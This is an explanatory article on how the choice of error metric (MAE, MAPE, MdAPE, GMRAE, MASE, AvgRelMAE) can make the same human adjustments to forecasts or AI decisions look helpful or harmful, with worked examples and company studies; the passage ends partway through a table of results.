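# How the choice of error metric changes conclusions about whether human oversight helps

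## What is compared when we ask whether human oversight helps

Human oversight means that a person can check, change or block the output of a forecasting system or an artificial intelligence (AI). To find out whether it helps, we compare the output before and after the person's corrections with what happened. We summarize the comparison with an error metric, a rule that turns a set of forecasts or decisions and their outcomes into one number. The same corrections, checked against the same outcomes, can look like an improvement under one metric and like damage under another.

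### A planner and a reviewer

Much of the evidence comes from companies that forecast demand for their products. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, describe the usual routine. Software produces a statistical forecast for each product, often for hundreds or thousands of products at a time, and managers then change some of these forecasts based on what they know. The software's number is the system forecast, the manager's change is a judgmental adjustment, and the result is the final forecast. If the manager makes no change, the final forecast is the same as the system forecast.

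A planner may know about a promotion or a lost customer that the software has no data on, which is a good reason to allow adjustments. But Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, that people tend to see patterns in random movements and adjust for them, and that they sometimes add information that the computer's forecast already includes. Finding out whether adjustments help in a given company requires records of both the original and the adjusted forecasts. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, includes such records. A reviewer may accept, adjust, defer or escalate a forecast, and the software keeps the original and logs each adjustment with its reason, author and time. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that runs on a large language model revises the forecasts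 instead of a person.

In the other setting, a reviewer accepts or overrules an AI's decision about a single case, such as a medical scan or an application for benefits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans, while a senior radiologist looks for errors in the resulting diagnoses. The paper divides the overseer's work into monitoring, which means watching the system's behaviour and output, and intervening, which can mean correcting an output, halting a process or passing a case to someone else. Reviewers usually have fewer options than planners. A planner can move a forecast by 3 units or by 300, but many reviewers can only accept or reverse a decision.

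### Errors in forecasts and errors in decisions

The error of a forecast is the gap between the forecast and the actual value. If a planner forecasts sales of 10 units and customers buy 8, the error is 2 units. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* defines error as the unpredictable part of an observation, so the word does not imply that the forecaster is to blame.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors in the units of the data, whatever their direction. It is easy to interpret for one product but hard to compare across products. The textbook chapter *Error measures* notes that an MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 units a month and poor for one that sells 30. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) addresses this by dividing each error by the actual value before averaging, so an error of 2 units on sales of 8 counts as 25%. When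 Davydenko and Fildes wrote, MAPE was the most popular metric in practice.

Decisions about single cases need other terms. Suppose an AI has to flag harmful cases. A miss is a harmful case that it lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. These terms come from signal detection theory, the study of how people and instruments tell a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who must spot a system's inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory treats misses and false alarms separately. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), for instance, assigns a separate value to each of the four possible outcomes: a miss, a false alarm, a harmful case flagged, and a harmless case let through.

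### Two months, two verdicts

Suppose demand for a product is 100 units one month and 10 the next. The system forecasts 60 and 12, and the planner changes these to 90 and 20.

| | Demand | System forecast | System error | Final forecast | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 units (40%) | 90 | 10 units (10%) |
| Month 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 units (20%) | 20 | 10 units (100%) |
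| Average | | | MAE 21, MAPE 30% | | MAE 10, MAPE 55% |

The planner reduced the mean absolute error (MAE) from 21 units to 10 but increased the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) from 30% to 55%.

In the busy month the planner removed 30 units of error, and in the slow month the planner added 8, for a net reduction of 22 units. But one unit is 1% of demand in the busy month and 10% in the slow one, so in percentage terms the planner removed 30 points of error in the busy month and added 80 in the slow one. *Error measures* expresses this as a formula in which MAPE is an average of absolute errors, each weighted by one divided by demand.

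Both figures are correct. MAE is the average monthly error in units. MAPE averages the errors as percentages of each month's demand, with the slow month counting as much as the busy one. A warehouse manager who pays for every unit of surplus or shortage has reason to use MAE. Someone who wants to know whether forecasts are dependable in both quiet and busy months may prefer MAPE, though a 100% error is easy to misread as a serious failure when the forecast was off by only ten units.

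A reviewer's record can split in much the same way. Imagine 1,000 cases of which 50 are harmful, a base rate of 5%, and suppose that an AI alone, a person alone, and the AI with a reviewer produce these invented results:

| | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Share of all cases | Average of miss rate and false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 60 | 70 | 7.0% | 13.2% |
| Person alone | 20 | 110 | 130 | 13.0% | 25.8% |
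| AI with reviewer | 5 | 100 | 105 | 10.5% | 10.3% |

The reviewer catches five harmful cases that the AI would have let through, but adds 40 false alarms. As a share of all cases, errors rise from 7.0% to 10.5%, so the reviewer seems to do harm. The last column averages two rates, misses as a share of the 50 harmful cases and false alarms as a share of the 950 harmless ones. That average falls from 13.2% to 10.3%, so by this measure the reviewer seems to help. Because harmful cases are rare here, one miss moves the average as much as 19 false alarms.

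### Four choices behind a verdict

Any claim that oversight helped or hurt depends on four choices: how to score one error, how to scale it, how to average the errors, and what to compare the result with. People often make several of these choices at once by picking a familiar metric.

An error metric determines how much an error of a given size and direction counts. Under MAE, an error of 20 units counts twice as much as an error of 10. Under mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squares of the errors, it counts four times as much. *Error measures* gives an example in which this difference changes the ranking of two forecasts. Demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is a flat 11, and the other follows the zigzag but is always half a unit too low. The zigzag forecast is better by both metrics. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10 and the forecasts stay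 the same, the zigzag forecast still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but it has the higher MSE, 11.25 against 9. Its error in that month is 10.5, compared with 9 for the flat forecast, and squaring magnifies the difference.

The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. MAE and MSE treat ten units too many and ten units too few as equally bad, which few businesses would. A loss function assigns a cost to each possible error, and even a crude one can show whether the planner helped in the two-month example. Suppose the company stocks exactly what it forecasts. The system forecast leaves it 40 units short and then 2 units over, while the final forecast leaves it 10 short and then 10 over. The planner has avoided 30 units of shortage but added 8 units of surplus. The change was worth making unless a surplus unit costs more than 3.75 times as much as a missing one. That is probably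 not the case for shampoo, but it might be for a fresh product with a thin margin, and then the company would have done better to keep the system forecast.

MAE and MAPE differ only in that MAPE divides each error by demand, and in the two-month example this scaling reverses the conclusion. Some scaling is hard to avoid when a company has many products, because otherwise the biggest sellers would dominate the result. Dividing by something other than demand, such as the typical error of a simple benchmark forecast for the same product, produces metrics with different properties. In the table of decisions, the numbers of harmful and harmless cases play a similar role.

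The effect of averaging is easier to overlook. If we weight each month's percentage error in the two-month example by demand, the busy month counts ten times as much as the slow one. The system's error is then 38% and the planner's 18%, so the planner is ahead again. *Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (2025) describes a large manufacturer's scorecard that shows a revenue-weighted percentage error next to the unweighted one. Fewer than a tenth of the company's parts bring in about 80% of its revenue, so an unweighted average mostly reflects parts that contribute little revenue.

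Even the kind of average used can change the conclusion. Davydenko and Fildes imagine a method that halves a benchmark's error on one data series and doubles it on another, giving error ratios of 1/2 and 2. The ordinary average of these ratios is 1.25, which makes the method look 25% worse than the benchmark, although the gain and the loss are proportionally equal. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 1 and shows no difference.

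The remaining choice is the comparator, the baseline against which the overseen system is judged. In demand forecasting it is normally the system forecast, which the company already has on file. A less accurate comparator would make both the system and the planner look better. For example, a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, would have put the second month's demand at 100 units and been off by 90, a much larger error than either of theirs.

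For decisions, the choice of comparator is more open to dispute. In the invented table, the person alone makes 130 errors, the AI with a reviewer makes 105, and the AI alone makes 70. A hospital whose staff used to read every scan unaided could truthfully report that adopting the AI with a reviewer reduced errors, while a hospital that had been running the AI unattended could truthfully report that adding a reviewer increased them. Gaube and colleagues list three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In a handover, the person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person steps in when the AI is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, reliably enough that the two together outperform either alone. The reviewer in the table meets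 the synergy standard if only misses are counted, but not if all errors are.

### Who acts on the figures

Companies use such figures to decide whether planners may keep adjusting forecasts. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) describes forecast value added as a common way to measure how much judgmental changes improve a system forecast. Its purpose, according to *Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2023), is to cut waste by removing human overrides that do not increase accuracy. In the two-month example, a company applying this rule would let the planner keep adjusting forecasts if it measured accuracy by MAE, but not if it used MAPE. Davydenko and Fildes, who found a similar split in a real manufacturer's records, warn that a company that bases its forecasting strategy on an inadequate metric will misallocate its resources. They also cite an earlier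 survey in which only 55% of companies believed that anyone was formally evaluating their forecasts, so many companies may not make this comparison at all.

For AI, the decision is often how much to rely on the person. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave. The EU has since postponed the obligations for these systems through an amendment, which the law firm Cooley reports entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027. Company policies on AI also rely on human review. Gaube and colleagues observe that many fields now regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, though what it should consist of is typically left unspecified.

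The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. It calls oversight effective only when the person's involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or improving the quality of decisions. The reviewer in the invented table prevents five harms but lowers the share of correct decisions, so whether that reviewer meets this standard depends on which of the two the assessor measures.

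## Why different error metrics reward different forecasts

Next month's demand could take many values, but a point forecast names only one. A predictive distribution gives the probability of each possible value. Even someone who knew the whole distribution would have to choose which number to report, and the best choice depends on the error metric. Kolassa made this point in the title of a 2020 commentary on a forecasting competition, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*.

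A planner can therefore improve a score either by using information about demand that the software lacks or by moving the forecast towards the number that the company's metric rewards. The second method requires no knowledge of demand.

### The best forecast under each metric

Under mean squared error (MSE), the best forecast is the mean of the demand distribution. This is because the expected squared error equals the variance of demand plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the mean, and a forecaster can change only the gap.

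Under mean absolute error (MAE), the best forecast is the median, the value that demand is equally likely to fall above or below. If a very low forecast is raised in small steps, each step brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from every outcome below it, by the same amount. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, which is the case until it reaches the median.

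The same argument works for mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), except that each unit of error is weighted by 1/y, where y is the actual demand. Low outcomes therefore count more than high ones, so the forecast should stop rising sooner. The best forecast is the median after weighting each outcome by 1/y, which statisticians call the (−1)-median. It is never above the ordinary median and is sometimes much lower, as *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) points out. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proves more generally that multiplying a metric by a weight that depends on the outcome changes the best forecast in the same way as multiplying the probabilities by that weight.

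*Error measures* illustrates the effect with an ordinary die. The average roll is 3.5, but always forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%. Always forecasting 3 lowers it to 61%, and always forecasting 2 lowers it to 52%. These lower forecasts score better mostly because a forecast of 3.5 is off by 250% when the roll is 1, which adds more to the total percentage error than the other five faces combined.

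### Demand between 10 and 50

If demand is equally likely to take any value from 10 to 50, its mean and median are both 30, so 30 is the best forecast under both MSE and MAE.

The best forecast under MAPE is the value f at which the outcomes below and above it have the same total weight. Adding up the weights 1/y gives ln(f/10) from 10 to f and ln(50/f) from f to 50, where ln is the natural logarithm. These are equal when f/10 = 50/f, so f² = 500 and f is about 22.4. Davydenko and Fildes cite this example from Kolassa and Schütz, rounding the answer to 22.

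Other ways of scaling the error give other answers for the same demand:

| Metric | Best forecast in general | Best forecast here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | mean | 30 |
| Mean absolute error | median | 30 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | median after weighting by 1/y | 22.4 |
| Mean squared percentage error | mean of 1/y divided by mean of 1/y² | 20.1 |
| Mean absolute error as a share of the forecast | median after weighting by y | 36.1 |
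| Mean squared logarithm of forecast/actual | geometric mean | 27.5 |

Dividing by the forecast instead of the actual value reverses the bias, because a high forecast then makes an error of a given size look smaller. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* found both effects when comparing ways to combine analysts' forecasts from a financial database. Methods that always gave estimates below the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors, while methods that gave higher estimates ranked better on errors relative to the forecast.

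If the software forecasts 30 every month and a planner who knows nothing about the product cuts each forecast to 22.4, the expected MAE rises from 10 to 11.5 units, but the expected MAPE falls from 44.1% to 38.2%. A company that uses MAPE would conclude that the planner adds value. If the software had forecast 22.4 and an equally ignorant planner had raised it to 30, the same company would conclude that the planner does harm. Even a flat 10% cut, from 30 to 27, lowers the expected MAPE to 40.5%. *Error measures* warns that a statistically savvy forecaster might be tempted to apply such a cut to every software forecast.

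The mean and the median coincide here only because demand is symmetric. Sales usually have a long upper tail, with many modest months and a few very good ones. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example of such a distribution, with a mean of 2. The best forecast is 2 under MSE, 1.678 under MAE and 0.693 under MAPE, so a forecaster who minimizes MAPE reports about a third of average demand.

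The same commentary shows that, for two independent products with this distribution, the MAPE-best forecasts sum to 1.386, while the MAPE-best forecast of their combined demand is 2.674. A planner who sensibly adjusts the product forecasts to match the total before ordering stock would make at least one of these scores worse. Squared error avoids this conflict because the best forecast is the mean, and the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

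MAE can also mislead when products sell rarely. *Error measures* considers items whose average demand is 0.05, 0.3 or 0.6 units per period, with sales arriving at random (a Poisson distribution). In all three cases the median is zero, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected MAE. For the item that averages 0.6, changing the forecast from 0.6 to 0 lowers the expected MAE from about 0.66 to 0.60 but raises the expected MSE from 0.60 to 0.96. A planner who changed the forecast for every such item to zero would look accurate by MAE, but a company that stocked to those forecasts would have none of these items to sell.

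### A skilled forecaster who loses

Gneiting simulated 100,000 trading days in a volatile asset to test how large this effect can be. One forecaster, the statistician, knows how the simulation generates prices and forecasts the true mean for each day. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. In the results below, lower errors are better, and 1.00 in the last two columns means 100%.

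| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by actual | Error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the metric | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician beats both rivals only on squared error, the one metric of the four for which the mean is the best forecast. The bottom row shows the same statistician after learning in advance which metric applies. The statistician knows nothing more about the asset, but now has the best score in every column by reporting a different number for each metric. For absolute error, that number is a little under half of the day's mean. For percentage error, it is practically zero, which guarantees an error of 100% every day but avoids the huge percentage errors that occur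 when the price is close to zero.

The simulation is an extreme case. Shampoo sales do not behave like this asset, and the pessimist's lead on absolute error is only 0.01. But the statistician's problem is common. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that forecasters in surveys are asked for their "best prediction" without being told what "best" means, so some may report a mean, others a median, and others a cautious or optimistic figure. A company that asks planners for "the forecast" also fails to specify which figure it wants. If the software reports means and the planner thinks in terms of a typical month, they are forecasting different quantities, and the choice of metric determines which looks more accurate.

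### The formulas used to judge adjustments

The metrics that matter most for company records differ in how they scale and average errors. In the formulas below, a is the absolute error of a forecast and y is the actual demand. We can also calculate a geometric mean by averaging the logarithms of the numbers and converting the result back, as in the last formula.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| MAPE | mean of 100 × a/y |
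| Median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) | median of 100 × a/y |
| Geometric mean relative absolute error (GMRAE) | geometric mean of a/b, where b is a benchmark's absolute error for the same product and period |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | mean of a/sᵢ, where sᵢ is the MAE of a naive forecast over the history of product i |
| Average relative MAE (AvgRelMAE) | exp(Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ), where rᵢ is the final forecast's MAE divided by the system forecast's MAE for product i, and nᵢ is the number of forecasts for it |

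MdAPE was meant to limit the effect of the very large percentage errors that low demand produces. Because it is a median, the size of the errors above it doesn't affect the result. Suppose five system forecasts have errors of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and a planner's adjustments change these to 5%, 10%, 25%, 90% and 200%. MdAPE falls from 30% to 25%, while MAPE rises from 30% to 66%. Davydenko and Fildes object that an improvement in MdAPE can hide more damaging errors in the upper half, which are often the ones a company cares about.

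GMRAE takes every error into account, but on a logarithmic scale, so reducing an error from 1 unit to 0.1 counts as much as reducing one from 100 units to 10. Suppose the software's forecast is off by 10 units twice, while the planner's is off by 1 and then by 40. GMRAE is 0.63, an apparent improvement of 37%, although the planner's average error is more than twice the software's.

Davydenko and Fildes show that GMRAE can also contradict squared error when two methods' errors have different distributions. The errors of their method A follow a heavy-tailed t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, so most are small and a few are very large. The errors of method B follow a normal distribution with the same variance. The two methods therefore have the same root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of MSE. But GMRAE is about 0.69, which puts A well ahead, because A makes more very small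 errors and the logarithm gives these great influence. When they reduce the variance of B from 3 to 2.5, the RMSE of A becomes 10% higher than that of B, yet GMRAE is 0.76 and still favours A. B is the better choice for a company that can easily absorb small errors but would be badly hurt by a rare large one.

A does better on MAE in the second comparison, with an average absolute error about 13% lower than B's. Whether A or B is better overall depends on how much the rare large errors matter.

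### Averaging across products

Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE as a replacement for percentage errors in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). The scaling factor sᵢ is the naive forecast's MAE, which is the average size of the change in demand from one period to the next in the product's history. It does not depend on demand in the month being tested, so MASE still works when sales that month are low or zero. Within one product, MASE rewards the same forecast as MAE.

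Davydenko and Fildes proved that MASE is an arithmetic mean of MAE ratios. All the errors for product i have the same divisor, sᵢ, so their scaled sum is the sum of the errors divided by sᵢ. The sum of the errors is nᵢ times the product's MAE. Product i therefore contributes nᵢ × MAEᵢ/sᵢ, and dividing the total for all products by the number of forecasts gives

MASE = Σ nᵢ(MAEᵢ/sᵢ) / Σ nᵢ.

An arithmetic mean of error ratios gives losses more weight than gains. Halving the benchmark's error lowers the ratio by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5, while doubling it raises the ratio by 1, from 1 to 2. The ratios of 1/2 and 2 in the earlier example therefore average 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse than the benchmark. If we divide the benchmark's errors by the method's instead, the average is still 1.25, but now the benchmark looks 25% worse than the method.

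This bias matters when someone takes a MASE above 1 as proof that a method is worse than the naive forecast. It matters less for comparing a planner with software, because MASE divides both their errors on a given product by the same number. But when MASE is averaged across products, the comparison depends on how much each product's demand fluctuated in the past. Say the software has an MAE of 10 on each of two products, and the planner has 5 on one and 20 on the other. If the scaling factor is 10 for both products, the planner does worse, with an average MASE of 1.25 against the software's 1. If it is 10 for the first product and 40 for the second, the planner does better with the same errors, averaging 0.5 against the software's 0.625.

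AvgRelMAE, which Davydenko and Fildes recommend instead, avoids both problems. For each product, it divides the final forecast's mean absolute error by the system forecast's. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios, so halving the error on one product cancels out doubling it on another. In this example, AvgRelMAE is exactly 1 whatever the demand history.

Forecasting benchmarks use a similar average. *It's TIME* (2026), which evaluates 12 forecasting models on 98 tasks, divides each model's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean of these ratios, partly because it is less sensitive to outliers. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *fev-bench*, which is that with a geometric mean, changing the baseline does not change the models' ranking.

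### Where the geometric mean misleads

Suppose a planner is responsible for two products with equal numbers of forecasts. Adjustments reduce the MAE of the first from 1 unit to 0.5 and increase the MAE of the second from 100 units to 150.

| Summary | Calculation | Verdict on the adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| AvgRelMAE | √(0.5 × 1.5) = 0.87 | 13% better |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1 | no change |
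| Total error | from 101 to 150.5 | 49% worse |

Davydenko and Fildes write that an AvgRelMAE below 1 means that adjustments reduce the MAE on average, which is true only if "on average" refers to proportional changes. They also recommend the metric for companies whose losses are proportional to the size of the error, but it matches such losses only within a single product. Across products it adds up logarithms, so saving half a unit on the first product outweighs 50 extra units of error on the second, and few companies have costs that work this way.

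The geometric mean of a set of positive numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean. For the same ratios of final to system error, the geometric mean therefore makes the planner look at least as good as the arithmetic mean does.

Total error is not a safe default either, because it depends on the units. Suppose the company counts the first product in pallets of 1,000 pieces and the second in single pieces. If we convert the first product's error to pieces, it falls from 1,000 to 500, and the planner now reduces total error by 41%, from 1,100 to 650. AvgRelMAE is 0.87 in either unit.

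Each average suits a different purpose. Total error suits a company that pays for every unit of error, provided that the units are comparable, and the surest way to make them comparable is to convert the errors into money. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) defends absolute error for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths on similar grounds: forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should incur a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although the percentage error is the same. The arithmetic mean of the ratios suits a company for which the software's errors cost about the same on every product, so that a 50% increase on one cancels a 50% reduction on another. The geometric mean suits comparisons of methods across tasks with no common unit, such as forecasting electricity demand and hospital admissions, when the aim is to find the method with the best typical proportional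 gain.

Very small errors cause a separate problem. A geometric mean of errors falls to zero if any one of them is zero, so a method can come first by being perfect on one series and quite bad on all the others, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes. *This Time is Different* (2025), which tests models on computer monitoring data, encountered this problem with series that stay constant for long stretches, so it uses a shifted geometric mean that remains stable when an error is zero. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. AvgRelMAE is less exposed because it averages the errors within each product before taking logarithms, but it still requires every product's MAE to be above zero. It also needs several forecasts per product. With only one forecast per product, it is the same as GMRAE and has all the same faults. In Davydenko and Fildes' experiments,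 the bias from having few forecasts became negligible with more than four per product.

### Two views of the remedy

Forecasters have proposed two solutions. One is to find a metric with sound statistical properties and make it the standard. In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) compared metrics on 191 economic time series for reliability, sensitivity to small changes, protection against outliers and other properties. They recommended GMRAE for calibrating a model and, for choosing between methods, the median of the relative errors if there are few series and MdAPE otherwise. Hyndman and Koehler tried the usual measures on three ordinary series, including Disney's stock returns and the sales of a lubricant, and found that only MASE was always finite and defined. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) adds that MASE fits the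 standard statistical tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, unlike various other criteria.

If a few months of near-zero demand can decide the result, the next few months may well reverse it, and a company should not change its planners' duties on that basis. Researchers have looked for a better measure but have not agreed on one. Tofallis's *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* proposes the logarithm of forecast divided by actual, which avoids MAPE's bias toward low forecasts. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a survey from the business school INSEAD, concludes that no measure is superior to all others. For reporting the results of a method, it favors MSE and symmetric MAPE, which divides each error by the average of forecast and actual. But when actual demand is zero, symmetric MAPE gives an error of 200% for any positive forecast,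 so a forecast of 1 and a forecast of 1,000 score the same.

The deeper objection, and the starting point of the other view, is that statistical properties describe how reliably a metric can be estimated, not how much an error matters. Gneiting argues that anyone who asks for a point forecast must either disclose the metric beforehand or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and then use only metrics that reward it. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, did both by announcing that it would use absolute error, which implied that teams should report their median.

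Under a company's own loss function, the best forecast can be one that none of the usual metrics rewards. Suppose that demand is again between 10 and 50, that the company stocks exactly what it forecasts, and that each surplus unit costs it 1 and each missing unit costs it 3. The best forecast is then 40, the level that demand stays below three times out of four. If a planner raises the system forecast from 30 to 40, the expected cost falls by a quarter, from 20 to 15, but the expected MAE rises from 10 to 12.5 and the expected MAPE from 44% to 66%. A company that judged the planner by either metric would therefore stop the planner from making this adjustment.

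On this view, reporting several metrics side by side does not solve the problem. Petropoulos and colleagues, citing Kolassa, write that it usually makes no sense to evaluate one point forecast with several error measures, since no single number can be best for all of them. Gneiting gives the example of the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates by five measures, including root mean squared error and MAPE, even though its staff could not have minimized both at once. He accepts multiple measures only if they all reward forecasting the same quantity.

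A forecaster who works with full distributions can easily choose the best point forecast for each metric. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) takes the median of each model's distribution when it measures absolute error and the (−1)-median when it measures MAPE, so each model is scored on its best forecast for that metric. Company records rarely allow this, because they contain one number from the software and one from the planner, usually without a note of what either was meant to estimate. An evaluator cannot recompute these forecasts for a different metric, but can choose the metric that matches the company's costs and accept that part of any difference in error may arise because the software and the planner were estimating different quantities.

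The costs of forecast errors are often uncertain and vary between products. This is the main practical argument for a standard metric, and also a reason to check whether one forecast performs best under many loss functions. Davydenko and Fildes chose MAE as the building block of AvgRelMAE on the stated assumption that the penalty is proportional to the error, but they allow a company to substitute MSE or another measure if its losses differ. They write that most organizations will insist on MAPE or something similar, and that a forecaster in that position has to deliver good results by the organization's metric while using a better one to find out how well the forecasts are performing.

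## Company records that show the same adjustments as helpful and harmful

Two large studies of company records reached opposite conclusions about judgmental adjustments. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes from four companies and found that adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average in three of them. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) compared experts' forecasts of drug sales in 35 countries with those of a statistical model. The experts did as well as the model at best, and more often they did worse.

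The metrics may explain part of the conflict. According to Davydenko and Fildes, the 2009 study relied mainly on MAPE, after discarding the most extreme 2% of errors, and on MdAPE, the median of the percentage errors. The 2010 study used the root mean squared percentage error, which squares each percentage error before averaging, so one error of 1,000% counts as much as 10,000 errors of 10%.

Forecasts of drug sales can have errors that large. In *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2011) used records from a Netherlands-based drug company with offices in 35 countries. They calculated the experts' average percentage error for each of 194 combinations of country and product category. The median was about 46%, and the highest was about 39,000%.

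But the 2009 and 2010 studies also covered different companies, products and software, and the people in them may not have been doing the same job. In their 2011 paper, Franses and Legerstee cite a survey of 42 such experts, 22 of whom did not use the model's forecast as a starting point. For this reason, Franses and Legerstee avoid the word "adjustment" for the difference between the expert's forecast and the model's. An expert who ignores the model is making a competing forecast rather than overseeing the model. To find out how much of the conflict comes from the metric, someone would have to apply the same metrics to both sets of records.

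It is easier to see what the metric does within a single set of records.

### Four companies and a possible ban

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on four such companies, gives the errors before and after adjustment. Three of the companies were manufacturers (of pharmaceuticals, food and household products) that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. In the table, the arrow points from the system forecast to the final forecast.

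| | Number of forecasts | MAPE (2% trimmed) | MdAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners lowered a forecast, both MAPE and MdAPE improved. When they raised one, MAPE got worse and MdAPE got better, because the typical forecast improved while a minority became much worse. In 34% of the upward adjustments, the planner raised a forecast that was already too high. These mistakes added 44 percentage points to the error on average, but only 22 at the median. Planners also tended to overshoot. The forecasts they raised were typically about 10% too low beforehand and about 9% too high afterwards.

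In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article for practitioners, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report that adjustments at the three manufacturers lowered MAPE by 3.6 percentage points. They add that banning upward adjustments and keeping the downward ones would have lowered it by over 20 points. That figure matches the average gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the gain from a ban would have been about 9 points, still well above 3.6.

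By MdAPE, the same ban would have done harm, because the median error of the 4,013 raised forecasts would have been 20.2% instead of 17.6%. Fildes and Goodwin consider a ban unrealistic for most companies and do not recommend one, but their estimate shows how directly a metric can lead to a rule about what planners may do.

At the retailer, upward adjustments roughly doubled the error under both metrics. Fildes and Goodwin learned that its planners were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, rather than typical demand, so that the company would know how much stock to hold. If the software forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550. MAPE and MdAPE were therefore unfair tests of their work, since neither treats a shortage as worse than a surplus of the same size.

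That does not prove the retailer's planners were right. They had never defined what they were forecasting, worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether they were overstocking. It is impossible to tell from the records whether these adjustments helped without knowing the costs of surplus and shortage.

This confusion is probably common. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe earlier laboratory experiments on service levels, which are targets for how reliably stock should cover demand. Forecasters let these targets influence their forecasts even when the experimenters told them to predict the most likely demand and gave them incentives to minimize error.

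### One manufacturer under ten metrics

Davydenko and Fildes used a longer run of records from one of the companies in the 2009 study, a maker of household and personal care products. The records contain 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products from March 2004 to July 2007. Planners changed 4,779 of these forecasts, or 69%. They raised 3,394 by an average of about 50% and lowered 1,385 by an average of about 25%.

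The next table gives the results under every metric Davydenko and Fildes applied. GMRAE and AvgRelMAE compare the final forecast directly with the system forecast, so the system forecast always scores 1. MAD/Mean divides each absolute error by the product's average demand. "Trimmed" metrics leave out the most extreme values.

| Error metric | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments | All adjustments | Overall result |
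|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% | 47.9% → 56.9% | worse |
| MAPE, 2% trimmed | 31.0% → 40.6% | 48.7% → 30.1% | 34.5% → 37.2% | worse |
| MdAPE | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% | 25.0% → 20.0% | better |
| GMRAE | 1 → 0.93 | 1 → 0.70 | 1 → 0.86 | better |
| GMRAE, 5% trimmed | 1 → 0.94 | 1 → 0.71 | 1 → 0.87 | better |
| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.96 → 0.90 | better |
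| MAD/Mean | 37% → 42% | 33% → 24% | 36% → 37% | slightly worse |
| MAD/Mean, 5% trimmed | 34% → 35% | 29% → 21% | 33% → 31% | better |
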